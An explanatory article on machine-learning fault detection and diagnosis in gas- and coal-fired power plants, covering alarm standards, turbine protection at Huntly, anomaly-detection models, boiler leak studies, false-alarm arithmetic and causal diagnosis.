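# AI fault diagnosis and automated response in power plants: safety, reliability and operator control

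## How a power plant is controlled and what an alarm asks of an operator

AI fault diagnosis in power plants uses machine learning, software that learns its rules from data instead of having engineers write them, to detect when a machine is running abnormally and work out why. Some systems also recommend a response, and a few can carry one out. Most of the work concerns gas turbines, steam turbines and boilers in plants that burn gas or coal. A missed fault in these plants can wreck a turbine, and a needless shutdown can take hundreds of megawatts off the grid. Their control rooms already have decades of automation and operators trained to supervise it, so what a learned system could add depends on what the older equipment already does.

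### From fuel to electricity

A combined-cycle gas plant uses the same fuel to generate electricity twice. In the gas turbine, a compressor compresses air, combustors burn fuel in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives both the compressor and a generator. The exhaust is still hot enough to boil water in the tubes of a heat-recovery boiler, and the steam drives a second turbine. Engineers cannot look inside a running combustor, so they rely on indirect evidence. For example, a ring of temperature sensors in the exhaust may show a cold patch when one combustor is burning badly.

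A coal-fired unit has only the steam half. Mills grind the coal to powder, air carries it into a furnace, and the heat boils water inside the boiler tubes that line the furnace walls. The steam expands through the high-, intermediate- and low-pressure sections of a turbine and condenses back to water, which feedwater pumps force into the boiler against the pressure inside it. If the pumps stop while the fire is still burning, the tubes soon hold too little water to carry the heat away.

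In both kinds of plant, heavy shafts turn in bearings, and engineers learn much about a shaft's condition from how its bearings vibrate. The plant's parts are so interdependent that a problem often shows up some distance from where it began.

### From sensor to shutdown

Sensors throughout the plant measure temperature, pressure, flow, speed and vibration. Their readings go to the distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the plant's control loops and show operators the plant's state and alarms. In a control loop, the DCS compares a reading with a target and adjusts equipment to reduce the difference. If the water level in the boiler falls, for example, it opens the feedwater valve a little. Most of the time these adjustments are enough, and operators don't need to notice them.

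*Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management* (Snelgar, 2015), a student dissertation based at a large coal-fired plant, describes what happens when the control loops can no longer hold a reading at its target. The reading drifts because a part has failed or because conditions have arisen that the designers did not foresee. An alarm alerts the operator, who has limited time to find and correct the problem. If the drift continues until people are at risk or damage would cost more than lost production, the plant shuts down automatically.

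That last layer is usually a protection system, separate fixed logic that shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a set limit, regardless of what the DCS or the operator is doing. This immediate shutdown, called a trip, may stop one machine or the whole unit. An operator can also trip a machine by hand. Standards grade protection functions by safety integrity level, which measures how dependable each one must be.

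The time an operator has to respond to an alarm varies widely. A steam turbine that starts to overspeed can become dangerous within seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alarm and act, whereas an overfilling tank may allow many minutes. Snelgar concludes that an alarm should never be the only barrier against a catastrophic failure.

Researchers now testing AI operators build on the same sequence. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of language-model agents running a simulated chemical plant, uses 22 alarms with thresholds set some margin before the protective limits. A worsening fault first raises an alarm, then triggers an interlock (a fixed rule that forces or blocks an action) and finally stops the plant. When an alarm sounds, the operator, human or software, has to choose the remedy, because acknowledging the alarm does not change the process.

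### Fixed protection at Huntly

The steam turbines at Huntly, a coal- and gas-fired station in New Zealand, show how much a plant can do automatically without AI. The four original 250 MW units date from the early 1980s and stand on flexible steel frames that protect them in an earthquake but make vibration hard to judge. As a turbine-generator accelerates to its working speed of 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), it passes through speeds at which the shaft or the frame resonates, and even a reasonably well-balanced machine shakes hard. Power Magazine's *Unique Monitoring Strategy for the Unique Huntly Power Station* reports vibration of 24 millimetres per second at 2,750 rpm. A single limit for all speeds would either trip healthy machines during run-up or miss faulty ones at full speed, so the engineers set limits for each speed band, with a lower "alert" level and a higher "danger" level.

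The trade publication NS Energy describes the resulting rules on unit 2. During run-up, an alert on vibration at the shaft's turning frequency, or at twice that frequency, makes the control system hold or reduce the speed. A danger reading trips the unit. Huntly's engineers call the reduction in speed a runback. Elsewhere, "runback" more often means a fast automatic cut in a running unit's output to a level the remaining equipment can sustain, for example after one of two feedwater pumps fails.

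Above 2,850 rpm, a danger reading at one bearing pedestal, the support that carries the bearing, no longer trips the turbine by itself. A second bearing must be at alert at the same time. This requirement, called voting, keeps one failed sensor or loose cable from shutting down a healthy machine, but it also means that a real fault that shakes only one bearing will not cause a vibration trip. A single reading is still enough to trip the turbine if the shaft shifts too far along its axis, or if the rotor and its casing expand by amounts that differ too much.

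Huntly's voting runs inside the DCS, so it is less separate from ordinary control than a protection system in the strict sense. But the voting rule is completely fixed, and an engineer can read it, feed in a test signal at the limit and check that the turbine's trip relay responds.

### What an alarm is for

ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation, reserves the word "alarm" for an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". A message that calls for no response should not be an alarm. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of an industry guide better known as EEMUA 191, therefore treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that an alarm must come early enough for the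 operator to finish the defined response before the situation gets worse.

To meet that definition, engineers and operators review the proposed alarms one at a time. They check whether each marks an abnormal condition, whether the operator must act to prevent a definite consequence, and whether another alarm already indicates the same problem. For each alarm they keep, Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a vendor's guide to the standard, recommends recording the likely cause, the consequence, the right response and the time available. Each alarm then comes with a short diagnosis that experienced staff wrote beforehand. These notes work well for a single alarm but help much less when forty arrive together, because staff wrote each one as if its alarm would occur alone.

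The standards therefore also limit how many alarms an operator should receive. According to a summary for power stations by the control-system maker ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than one alarm every ten minutes during steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* gives 12 alarms an hour as the most a person can manage over the long term, a figure common to EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. At that rate, the operator has five minutes to read, check and deal with each alarm, on top of other duties.

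An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. Under EEMUA 191, a flood starts when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in a ten-minute period. In a table of typical targets that Emerson printed with VanCamp's article, the target is for floods to take up less than 1% of the time, and the action limit is 5%. Average alarm rates can hide floods. VanCamp gives the example of a system that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, above the target of 12 but below the usual action limit of 18, yet had long stretches that no operator could have handled. In badly performing systems, peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common.

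These numbers come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the standards committees, so they are less well supported than their precision suggests. VanCamp, who sat on one of the committees, says the numbers need more research into how operators actually perform.

Alarm floods tend to follow a trip, which is also when the operator has most to do. One failed pump can trigger separate alarms for the pump itself, low flow and low pressure. A unit trip multiplies this across the plant, because hundreds of readings leave their normal range when the plant stops. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reports that at nuclear plants hundreds of alarms often arrive in the first several minutes after a trip. For coal plants, another Power Magazine article suggests logic that reverses the alarms after a trip, so that the operator is alerted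 to fuel equipment that is still running, which is urgent, and not to equipment that has stopped.

Ordinary engineering can eliminate many alarms. Snelgar's coal-fired plant had never managed its alarms systematically. Six months of records showed that a few sources caused many of them, including the level in a coal mill's reject hopper and the acidity reading in a water-treatment plant. Snelgar estimated that fixing the worst sources could cut the alarm rate by 40%. A machine-learning system meant to reduce alarms should be compared with a plant that has already made such fixes.

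### The Milford Haven flood

The best-known alarm flood happened at the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion and fires on 24 July 1994. The official investigation, which Snelgar quotes, found that operators were receiving an alarm every two to three seconds. At that rate they would receive 200 to 300 in ten minutes, while ten in that time now mark the start of a flood. Operators were cancelling alarms because they were a nuisance, without necessarily understanding them, and their chance of recovering control shrank as the upset went on.

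Besides too many alarms, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists a control valve that was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the wrong valve reading, and any operator or software that relied on it would have been working from false information.

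### Four tasks in one breakdown

The Milford Haven operators knew that something was wrong but did not have a correct explanation in time to act. Dealing with a fault involves four easily confused tasks: detecting that something is abnormal, diagnosing the cause, choosing a response and carrying it out. NS Energy's detailed account of a breakdown on Huntly's unit 2 in May 2024 shows how these tasks differ.

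The unit came back into service on 16 May after an inspection of its low-pressure blades. Vibration at the bearing pedestals rose soon after start-up but stayed below the alarm limits. On 27 May the unit tripped because of an unrelated boiler fault. The next run-up skipped two speed holds because no reading had passed an alarm limit, and the unit reached 130 MW with its vibration still high. The operator was uneasy and called the predictive maintenance engineer, who logged in remotely to the separate vibration-monitoring system. That system already showed an alarm for vibration at the shaft's turning frequency, a measurement the control-room screens did not display.

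An operator first suspected a problem, and an alarm that the operator could not see confirmed it. The senior operator and the engineer then chose to shut the unit down without knowing the cause. Diagnosis took days longer. Inspection found no significant rubbing or wear in the places the engineers suspected first. A cautious test run, with pauses at five speeds up to 3,000 rpm, traced the problem to the intermediate-pressure turbine, whose shaft ran off-centre throughout. The DCS does not use that measurement above 600 rpm. When the engineers opened the casing, they found blades missing from both the rotor and the stationary rows.

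Huntly's automatic protection never tripped the damaged turbine for vibration because the readings it monitored stayed within their limits. This is evidence that plants with fixed protection still need skilled people. It is weaker evidence for AI than it may seem, because a vibration alarm already existed and putting it on the operator's screen would not have required machine learning.

Most plants divide diagnosis between software and specialists in a similar way. EPRI's *A Discussion on Automated Diagnostics* (2022) describes software that compares live readings with predicted ones and raises an alarm when they diverge. The software could detect a problem with a motor but could rarely identify the faulty component. To determine that a bearing was degrading, for example, specialists combined the data with inspections and their own experience, sometimes over days. An earlier account by EPRI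 staff, Power Magazine's *New Tools for Diagnosing and Troubleshooting Power Plant Equipment Faults*, explains part of the delay. Plant engineers had no spare time to study trends, and inspection results often sat in databases that only the technician who had collected them could open.

A trip, by contrast, requires no diagnosis. When a turbine overspeeds, the protection logic stops it without identifying the cause, because stopping is nearly always the right response. Engineers made that decision years earlier and set it as a limit. Automatic trips of this kind long predate machine learning, and Huntly's vibration protection dates from 1994, so letting a machine shut down a power plant without human approval is a long-accepted practice.

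When vibration is rising but has not reached a limit, whether to keep running, cut the load or stop depends on the cause. A model that decides this, whether it advises an operator or acts by itself, uses patterns learned from past data that no engineer wrote down as a rule. Nobody can check it as they would check Huntly's voting logic, by reading the rule and testing the relay at its limit.

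## How models detect that a gas turbine or boiler is behaving abnormally

Huntly's separate vibration limits for each speed band are a simple, manual way to account for how a machine is running. A normal-behaviour model accounts for many operating conditions at once. It is trained on data recorded while the equipment was healthy, and predicts what each sensor should read at the current load, speed and air temperature. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual, and a large residual that persists triggers a warning.

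Such a model can be trained without examples of faults, so it can detect a fault that nobody at the plant has seen before, but it does not identify the cause.

### From healthy data to a warning

Engineers first choose a period of healthy operation, which can be hard because a fault may begin long before anyone finds it. *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions* (2019) used records from 112 gas turbines, 12 of which had developed a fault in a stator vane, a fixed blade that directs the flow. The researchers ignored the month before experts found each fault, since the turbine might already have been deteriorating. Experts had found no particular fault in the data from the other 100 turbines, but this did not guarantee that those machines were healthy.

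The next step is to train the model. A regression model, the simplest choice, predicts one reading from several others:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

For a bearing temperature ŷ, the inputs x might be load, shaft speed and oil temperature. Training finds the coefficients b that make the squared errors on the healthy data as small as possible. The residual is then the measured value minus the predicted one:

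r = y − ŷ

If the model predicts a bearing temperature of 78 °C and the sensor reads 84 °C, the residual r is 6 °C. To judge whether that is unusually large, engineers divide it by s, the standard deviation of the residual when the equipment is healthy, giving z = r/s. If s is 1.5 °C, the bearing is four standard deviations hotter than predicted. Engineers should calculate s from healthy data that the model was not trained on, because the model fits its training data too closely, which would make s too small.

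A plant has thousands of sensors, and an autoencoder can predict many of them together. This is a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses the n readings x into a shorter list of numbers, h = f(x), and the decoder rebuilds the readings from that list, x̂ = g(h). The short list has no room for a plain copy, so the network has to rely on the ways in which healthy readings move together. It rebuilds healthy readings well and unfamiliar combinations badly. One common measure of how badly is the root-mean-square reconstruction error:

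E = √[ (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² ]

Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method than the autoencoder, also compresses the readings, but only with weighted sums. In simulations where one sensor's average shifted away from the others, *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Correlated Sensor Data* (2025) found PCA more sensitive than an autoencoder, but also more prone to false positives when anomalies were rare.

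The reconstruction error E ignores how the residuals of different sensors relate to each other. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D = √( rᵀ C⁻¹ r )

Here r is the list of residuals and C is their covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair varies together on healthy data. Suppose two neighbouring temperature sensors have scaled residuals with a correlation of 0.9, so the residuals nearly always rise and fall together. If both residuals are two standard deviations high, D is about 2.1. If one is two high and the other two low, D is about 8.9, because that pattern is much more unusual for these sensors. E is 2 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

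With many sensors, however, C is hard to estimate reliably. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025), which studies heating equipment rather than power plants, therefore tried both scores with its autoencoder and treated the choice as a setting to tune. It set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, so 1% of the training records exceed it. On a plant that records once a minute, 1% is about 14 readings a day.

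To stop isolated readings from causing warnings, the heating study added a persistence counter. It rises by one for each abnormal reading in normal operation, falls by one for each normal reading, and doesn't change when an anomaly coincides with maintenance. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which used a benchmark of simulated aircraft engines, proposed a stricter rule requiring five windows in a row to exceed the threshold. This delays the first warning by about 2% of an engine's recorded running life.

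### Uneven exhaust temperatures

Normal-behaviour models work well on the ring of thermocouples (temperature sensors) in a gas turbine's exhaust, because the readings form a steady pattern when every combustor burns evenly. A faulty fuel nozzle or a cracked combustor liner disturbs part of that pattern. The model predicts each thermocouple's reading from the load, the air temperature and the other thermocouples in the ring. A combustor problem is likely if three neighbouring thermocouples read well below their predictions for half an hour, but if only one does, the first thing to check is the thermocouple itself.

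In *On Accurate and Reliable Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Combustors*, Yan and Yu (2019), two engineers at the manufacturer General Electric, tested learned features on one heavy-duty turbine with 27 thermocouples. Their data, sampled once a minute, covered three months without faults and four months containing ten fault events. They trained an autoencoder on 13,791 healthy samples and took 12 numbers from its compressed layer. They then used those numbers, from labelled healthy and faulty periods, to train a classifier, a model that sorts samples into categories. For the baseline, they gave the same classifier 12 features that engineers had designed, such as the highest temperature and the standard deviation across the thermocouples.

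With the false-positive rate held at 1%, Yan and Yu detected about 99% of the fault samples using the learned features and about 96% using the engineers' features. There were only 300 fault samples, so the difference amounts to roughly nine minutes of data. They also split the samples randomly between training and testing, so neighbouring minutes of one event could appear in both sets, which makes the test easier than detecting a new fault. The result is good evidence that an autoencoder can find useful patterns in exhaust temperatures, but because they removed the part-load data, it does not cover a turbine whose output regularly rises and falls with grid demand.

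Fault detection has to account for part-load running because the exhaust temperature pattern changes then even when the combustors are healthy. *Gas turbine circumferential temperature distribution model* describes a simulation of several combustors in which the hot gas mixes and rotates as it passes through the turbine. It examines how air temperature, fuel flow and a worn compressor alter the exhaust pattern without any combustor fault. Because the gas rotates, a cold patch may not appear directly behind the combustor that caused it.

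### A leaking boiler tube

Boiler tube leaks are the most expensive common fault in a coal plant. According to the review *Advances in Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Thermal Power Plants* (2023), they accounted for 54% of plant outages in a survey covering 2013 to 2017, and one repair can cost $2 million to $10 million.

A boiler tube leak changes several measurements at once. The plant loses water, so operators or control loops add more make-up water. Steam escaping into the furnace increases the volume of gas that the induced-draught fans must remove, so the fans work harder to keep the furnace pressure steady. Tubes downstream of the leak receive less cooling water or steam, so their metal may run hotter, while steam spraying on nearby tubes may cool them. Each change can have other causes. For example, make-up water use may rise because someone has opened a drain. But all three changes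 together, with the unusual metal temperatures confined to one part of the boiler, are difficult to explain without a leak.

*Leak detection in a subcritical boiler*, by Panday, Shadle and colleagues at the US National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) and ABB, examines a real leak at a 300 MW coal unit. The researchers used a single ratio, the feedwater flowing into the boiler divided by the steam flowing out. The ratio stays close to one in a boiler without leaks. A leak raises it, because the pumps must supply water that never reaches the steam meter. The raw ratio fluctuated too much to compare with a threshold, so the researchers smoothed it. Their optimal filter reacted on average about eight hours sooner than an ordinary exponential moving average, but false alarms remained common when the boiler moved away from its usual steady load.

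*Online System ID for Predicting Power Plant Performance Throughout Cycling Operations* (Shadle, Agbleze and colleagues, 2021) compares a fixed detection threshold with one that varies with load. The fixed threshold, set at three standard deviations, was exceeded by 18% of samples in normal running and 44% during a leak. Scaling the threshold to load cut these figures to 2% and 35%. This change, which required no neural network, removed almost nine-tenths of the false crossings, but also about a fifth of those during the leak.

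*Intelligent Steam Power Plant Boiler Waterwall Tube Leakage Detection* (Khalid, Lim and colleagues, 2020) relied mainly on metal temperatures to detect a leak in a tube lining the furnace wall at another plant. The data covered ten healthy days and ten days from the early stage of the leak, with readings every second from 38 sensors, nearly all of which measured steam or metal temperatures. Of four standard classifiers, a support vector machine scored best at 88.2%, and the other three scored between 84.2% and 86.8%. When the researchers dropped 17 sensors that nearly duplicated others, the best score rose to 90.5%.

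These scores may overstate how well the classifiers recognise a leak. One of the 38 sensors measured the generator's output, which differed substantially between the healthy days and the leak days. A classifier could partly separate the two periods by output, which would not help it detect the next leak.

The plant's own control loops can also hide a leak. In a gas turbine test that Shadle and colleagues describe, the experimenters let 10% of the working gas escape. The controller added fuel and kept the turbine running normally, so the controlled reading showed little sign of the leak. But the detection software also used the controller's output to predict how the turbine should respond to each command, and it flagged the leak within seven seconds. A 10% leak is large, however, and the small holes that operators most want to find develop over days.

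Mitsubishi Power's *TEPCO FP and MHPS Confirm Efficacy of Jointly Developed Advanced Fault Detection* (2017) announced an early commercial example, a model that the Japanese generating company TEPCO Fuel & Power designed with the manufacturer Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems (MHPS) for the coal-fired Hitachinaka station. On data from past malfunctions, the model detected signs of a tube leak one month before it occurred, which would be enough time to plan a repair. But the companies already knew about the leak when they ran the test, and the announcement does not report how many warnings the model would have raised in months without one.

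### Too few faults to learn from

Engineers can train a normal-behaviour model without fault examples, but they still need some to test it. Classifiers need fault examples for both training and testing. Power plants supply very few because faults are rare, owners keep the data confidential, and nobody will deliberately damage a turbine to collect more.

In *AI Adoption for Steam Boiler Trip Prevention in Thermal Power Plants*, Ismail, Al-Kayiem and Kazem (2024) trained neural networks on 32 variables from a coal plant with three 700 MW units. They reported that the networks flagged all six boiler trips before the plant's control system or at the same time. However, they used 70% of the data for each trip to train the networks and the other 30% to validate them, so the networks had already learned from part of every trip they detected. They also left out the furnace and fan measurements, where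 a leak's effect on draught would appear.

In *Transfer Learning-based Adaptive Diagnosis for Power Plants under Varying Operating Conditions*, Han and Kwon tested whether a neural network trained on one gas turbine trip could detect others at a Korean combined-cycle plant. Their data, from 118 turbine sensors, covered eight trips over four years, with 128 normal and 128 abnormal one-hour windows for each. They trained a network on each trip and tested it on the other seven. Each network did well on its own trip, but most did badly on the others, often giving every window the same label. Further training on 60 windows from the new trip raised the scores almost to the level of a network trained on both trips in full. The method still worked when only a small share of those windows was abnormal. Performance dropped sharply without any abnormal windows, which a plant won't have for a kind of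 fault it has not yet experienced.

One solution is to create artificial fault data. Han and Kwon (2025), in *Synthetic Fault Data Generation for Gas Turbine Power Plant Diagnosis*, turned each ring of exhaust temperature readings into an image and added three patterns of imbalance to healthy images. They trained an image-recognition network on the healthy and altered images, then tested it on real faults. It outperformed models trained only on healthy data, including on data from a second plant not used in training. The method works for exhaust temperatures because engineers know roughly how a bad combustor changes the readings around the ring. It is much less suited to faults whose effects they cannot even roughly predict.

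Other researchers simulate faults and look for methods that can learn from a few examples, an approach called few-shot learning. In *Kalman Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Fault Detection in Combined Cycle Gas Turbines*, Belay, Bernardino and colleagues (2026) simulated a combined-cycle plant on an offshore platform. They produced five one-week series of hourly readings, including make-up water flow, steam flow and turbine power. Two of the series contained a slowly growing leak in a steam generator.

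Their method begins with a small neural network that converts each hour's readings into a point in a space of four dimensions. It averages the points of a few labelled leak hours to obtain a "prototype" for leaks, does the same for healthy hours, and gives each new hour the label of the nearer prototype. With only four examples of each, the prototype jumps about according to which four the software happens to draw. Belay and colleagues steady it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements:

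new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest prototype − old estimate)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1, so each round of training moves the estimate only part of the way.

| Method, with four examples of each class per round | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman prototypical network | 90.5% | 2.0 points |
| Matching network | 89.2% | 3.6 points |
| Ordinary prototypical network | 85.6% | 3.9 points |
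| Model-agnostic meta-learning | 77.7% | 9.7 points |
| Relation network | 63.9% | 12.5 points |

The filter clearly improves on an ordinary prototypical network, and its results vary less from run to run, but its lead over the matching network is small. The figure of four examples applies to only one round of training. Over 50 rounds, the software could draw on 80% of the labelled hours, far more leak data than a plant would have after its first leak. An error rate near 10% is also high for continuous use. If the same rate applied to healthy hours, the operator would get about two false alarms a day.

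Detection scores from a simulator also may not carry over to a plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Neither is a power plant, and the disturbances were deliberate manipulations, not natural faults. Blakely held false alarms to 0.1% in each case. On the simulator, the classical statistical methods detected six of the seven disturbances every time. On the facility's data, detection rates fell by different amounts for different methods, and the neural networks had the lowest rates. An engineer who chooses a detector based on simulated results could therefore pick the wrong one.

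### Why most warnings can be false

Even a detector with good scores can produce mostly false warnings, because faults are rare. Suppose a type of machine develops one fault per 1,000 machine-days. A detector catches 95% of the faults and gives a false warning on 2% of healthy days. Over 1,000 machine-days it will produce, on average, 0.95 genuine warnings and 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 false ones. The share of warnings that are genuine is

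0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 4.5%

An operator who investigates 20 warnings will probably find at most one fault. Catching every fault would raise the share of warnings that indicate real faults to only 4.8%. Reducing false warnings to 0.1% of healthy days would raise it to 49%, so lowering the false-warning rate would help more than catching more faults.

The simplest way to reduce false warnings is a persistence rule, which requires warnings on consecutive days before raising an alarm. If the chance of a false warning is 2% each day and the days are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The table assumes that a fault is detectable for just enough days to satisfy the rule, with a 95% chance of detection on each day.

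| Rule | Faults caught | False warnings per 1,000 machine-days | Share of warnings that are genuine | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn at once | 95% | 20 | 4.5% | None |
| Two days in a row | 90% | 0.4 | 69% | 1 day |
| Three days in a row | 86% | 0.008 | 99% | 2 days |
| Two days in a row, when half of false warnings recur the next day | 90% | 10 | 8% | 1 day |

The last row is probably closer to conditions in a real plant. Waiting a day filters out a burst of electrical noise, but it does little to filter out a drifting sensor or a week of unusual load, because these are still present the next day.

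The harm from the delay depends on the fault. A compressor that gathers dirt over weeks will be little worse after two more days. For tube leaks, Shadle and colleagues cite an earlier method that gave about two days' notice of failure, and a three-day rule would use up all of it. A turbine overspeed leaves only seconds to respond, so this kind of rule is unsuitable for it.

Published false-alarm rates, such as those in *Integrating Deep Learning Algorithms for Fault Prediction and Thermal Efficiency Optimization* (AL-zaidi, 2026), are hard to use in this calculation. The study used 36 months of data from a 750 MW combined-cycle plant, with 187 sensor channels and 14 types of fault. A network combining several deep-learning methods classified 94.3% of test windows correctly, compared with 82.4% for a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and 75.6% for fixed thresholds. The network's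 false-alarm rate was 12.9%, or 8.8% after smoothing over five minutes, compared with 24.3% for the thresholds. It gave an average of 18.2 minutes' notice before a fault was confirmed, while the thresholds gave two to five minutes.

But the same paper reports that the network correctly recognised 98.1% of healthy windows. It therefore flagged 1.9% of them, so the 8.8% figure must measure something else. The paper also reports that the network produced 31.4% fewer false alarms than the thresholds. That roughly matches the effect of the smoothing, whereas a fall from 24.3% to 8.8% would be a 64% reduction. An operator would want to know the number of false warnings per machine per day, which none of these percentages gives.

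Siren-X, an early-warning application from Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), is one of the larger systems in service. It compares live readings with expected values and sounds an alarm when the difference reaches a set size. KEPCO describes the data platform that Siren-X runs on in Power Magazine's *AI-Driven Big Data Platform Revolutionizes Power Plant Operations*. By 2023 the platform covered 19 thermal plants and about 230,000 sensor channels, and KEPCO has since extended it to about 17 GW of capacity. This is good evidence that a utility can install such software on a large scale, but KEPCO gives no detection rate or false-warning rate for Siren-X. The article reports a 29% year-on-year improvement in forced outages, the unplanned losses of generating units, but credits it to 12 applications that employees of one subsidiary wrote.

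### When normal changes

A model that passes every test at installation can still become less accurate as the plant changes, because it describes the plant as it was during training. Engineers call this model drift. It usually causes more false warnings, but it can also hide faults.

Faulty sensors are a frequent cause of large residuals, the gaps between measured and predicted values. A failing thermocouple may read slightly higher or lower each week while the temperature stays the same, and the residual grows just as it would if the temperature were really changing. In AL-zaidi's records, temperature-sensor drift was the most common of the 14 fault types, with 23 events. Failed pressure transmitters accounted for another 15, bringing the two types to 30% of all events. A warning about a bad sensor is useful to the instrument technician, but an operator who reduces load because of it loses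 output unnecessarily.

Load changes move many readings together, and thick metal takes time to warm up or cool down, so a model trained on steady running will be wrong during a ramp. NETL's work gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Shadle and colleagues report a statistical classifier that confused leak and no-leak samples in 40 of 7,565 cases across all loads, but in only one of 5,054 samples above 90% of full load. In *Data analytics for leak detection in a subcritical boiler* (2021), Indrawan, Shadle and colleagues used the same family of methods at a 650 MW coal unit and kept errors below 1% with only four of 81 process variables. Both results come from leaks the researchers already knew about.

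Engineers can correct readings for some of these effects. For example, the study of 112 gas turbines included measurements converted to standard conditions of 15 °C and one atmosphere. Such corrections are never complete. The aircraft-engine study also adjusted for operating conditions, but their remaining influence was still the main source of error in the data sets with several operating regimes.

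When a plant switches to coal with more ash or moisture, the coal burns differently, temperatures shift along the boiler, and the unit needs more coal for the same output. If the model has no input for coal quality, it will compare the new readings with the pattern it learned from the old coal and raise warnings about a boiler that is working properly.

Cleaning a compressor, replacing blades or realigning a shaft changes how the machine behaves, so the model's old predictions may be wrong as soon as the machine restarts. Engineers have to retrain the model on data from the rebuilt machine and validate it before relying on it. Collecting that data takes weeks, and mistakes made during reassembly tend to appear in the same period.

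Retraining too soon can make the model treat a fault as normal. After its blade inspection, Huntly's unit 2 ran for 11 days with raised vibration that stayed below the alarm limits, so an engineer who used the alarm record to select healthy data could have included all 11 days. A model trained on that data would have predicted high vibration, and the residual (measured minus predicted vibration) would have stayed small while the turbine ran with missing blades.

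Software that updates itself continuously runs the same risk, even though nobody chooses the data. The NETL system that found the gas turbine leak in seven seconds keeps re-estimating its model from recent readings so that it can follow ordinary changes in the machine. A sudden leak still stands out, but the model may adapt to one that grows slowly enough and treat it as normal. Freezing the model avoids this, but false warnings then become more frequent as the plant ages, until someone retrains the model.

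## How the cause of an alarm is diagnosed

A warning from a normal-behaviour model means that a reading is abnormal for the current conditions. Finding the cause is a separate problem, because one fault changes many readings and several faults can change the same reading.

A boiler tube leak may set off warnings about make-up water, fans and tube temperatures at once. A single alarm can also have several possible causes. If an alarm sounds because more feedwater is entering a boiler than steam is leaving it, a tube may be leaking, someone may have left a drain valve open, or the steam flow meter may be reading low. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a design for diagnosing industrial faults with language models, notes that naming a fault takes extra information that links the deviation to known types of fault. That information can come from labelled examples of past faults, engineers' knowledge of the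 plant, or documents.

The sensor with the largest residual is often a poor guide to the cause of an alarm. In *Deep Analysis Net with Causal Embedding*, a General Electric project for coal plants, Xue (2021) warns that ranking sensors one at a time usually finds the most affected reading, which may be far from the cause. Xue's software learns from normal data which variables depend on which, then looks for dependencies that change during a fault. In a simulated chemical plant, one fault changed the share of a single component in the feed. The software found altered dependencies involving the purge valve, the purge flow and the concentration of that component in the purge, the stream that removes it from the plant. Xue also ran the software on 13 months of data from a coal unit, Barry Unit 5, where it detected all 28 recorded coal-mill events. The Barry results cover only detection, so they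 do not show that the software could find causes in a real plant.

### One alarm, three kinds of diagnosis

A trained classifier treats the feedwater alarm as a sorting problem. Engineers collect past cases of tube leaks, open drains and faulty meters, label each one, and train the classifier on the readings from around that time. For a new alarm, it calculates a score z for each cause and usually converts the scores to percentages with a formula called softmax:

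pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

A classifier gives each possible cause of an alarm a score, then converts the scores to percentages with the softmax function. For example, scores of 2.0 for a leak, 0.5 for an open drain and 0.1 for a faulty meter become 73%, 16% and 11%. A classifier is fast, and engineers can test it on thousands of cases. But it needs labelled examples of every cause, which plants rarely have, and its percentages always add up to 100%, even when the real cause is none of the three.

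Engineers build a causal model from how the plant works, drawing arrows from each cause to its effects. A leak has arrows to both lost water and higher fan load, while an open drain has an arrow only to lost water. A probabilistic version gives each effect a probability and uses Bayes' rule to update the likelihood of each cause as evidence arrives.

Suppose the operator checks the fans and finds them working harder than the load explains. The figures below are invented for illustration.

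| Cause | Share of past alarms | Chance of hard-working fans | Probability after checking the fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube leak | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Open drain | 50% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Faulty meter | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |

The calculation for the leak is:

P(leak | fans) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

Out of 100 such alarms, 20 would occur with the fans running hard, and leaks would have caused 16 of those. The result depends heavily on each cause's share of past alarms. If leaks had caused only 2% of them, the same evidence would raise the probability of a leak to about 25%.

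If unusual tube temperatures accompany 60% of leaks and 10% of the other cases, finding them multiplies the odds of a leak by six, which raises its probability from 80% to 96%. Like any "naive Bayes" model, this calculation assumes that the fans and the temperatures vary independently for any given cause. A switch to wetter coal can shift both together, and the model would then count one piece of evidence twice.

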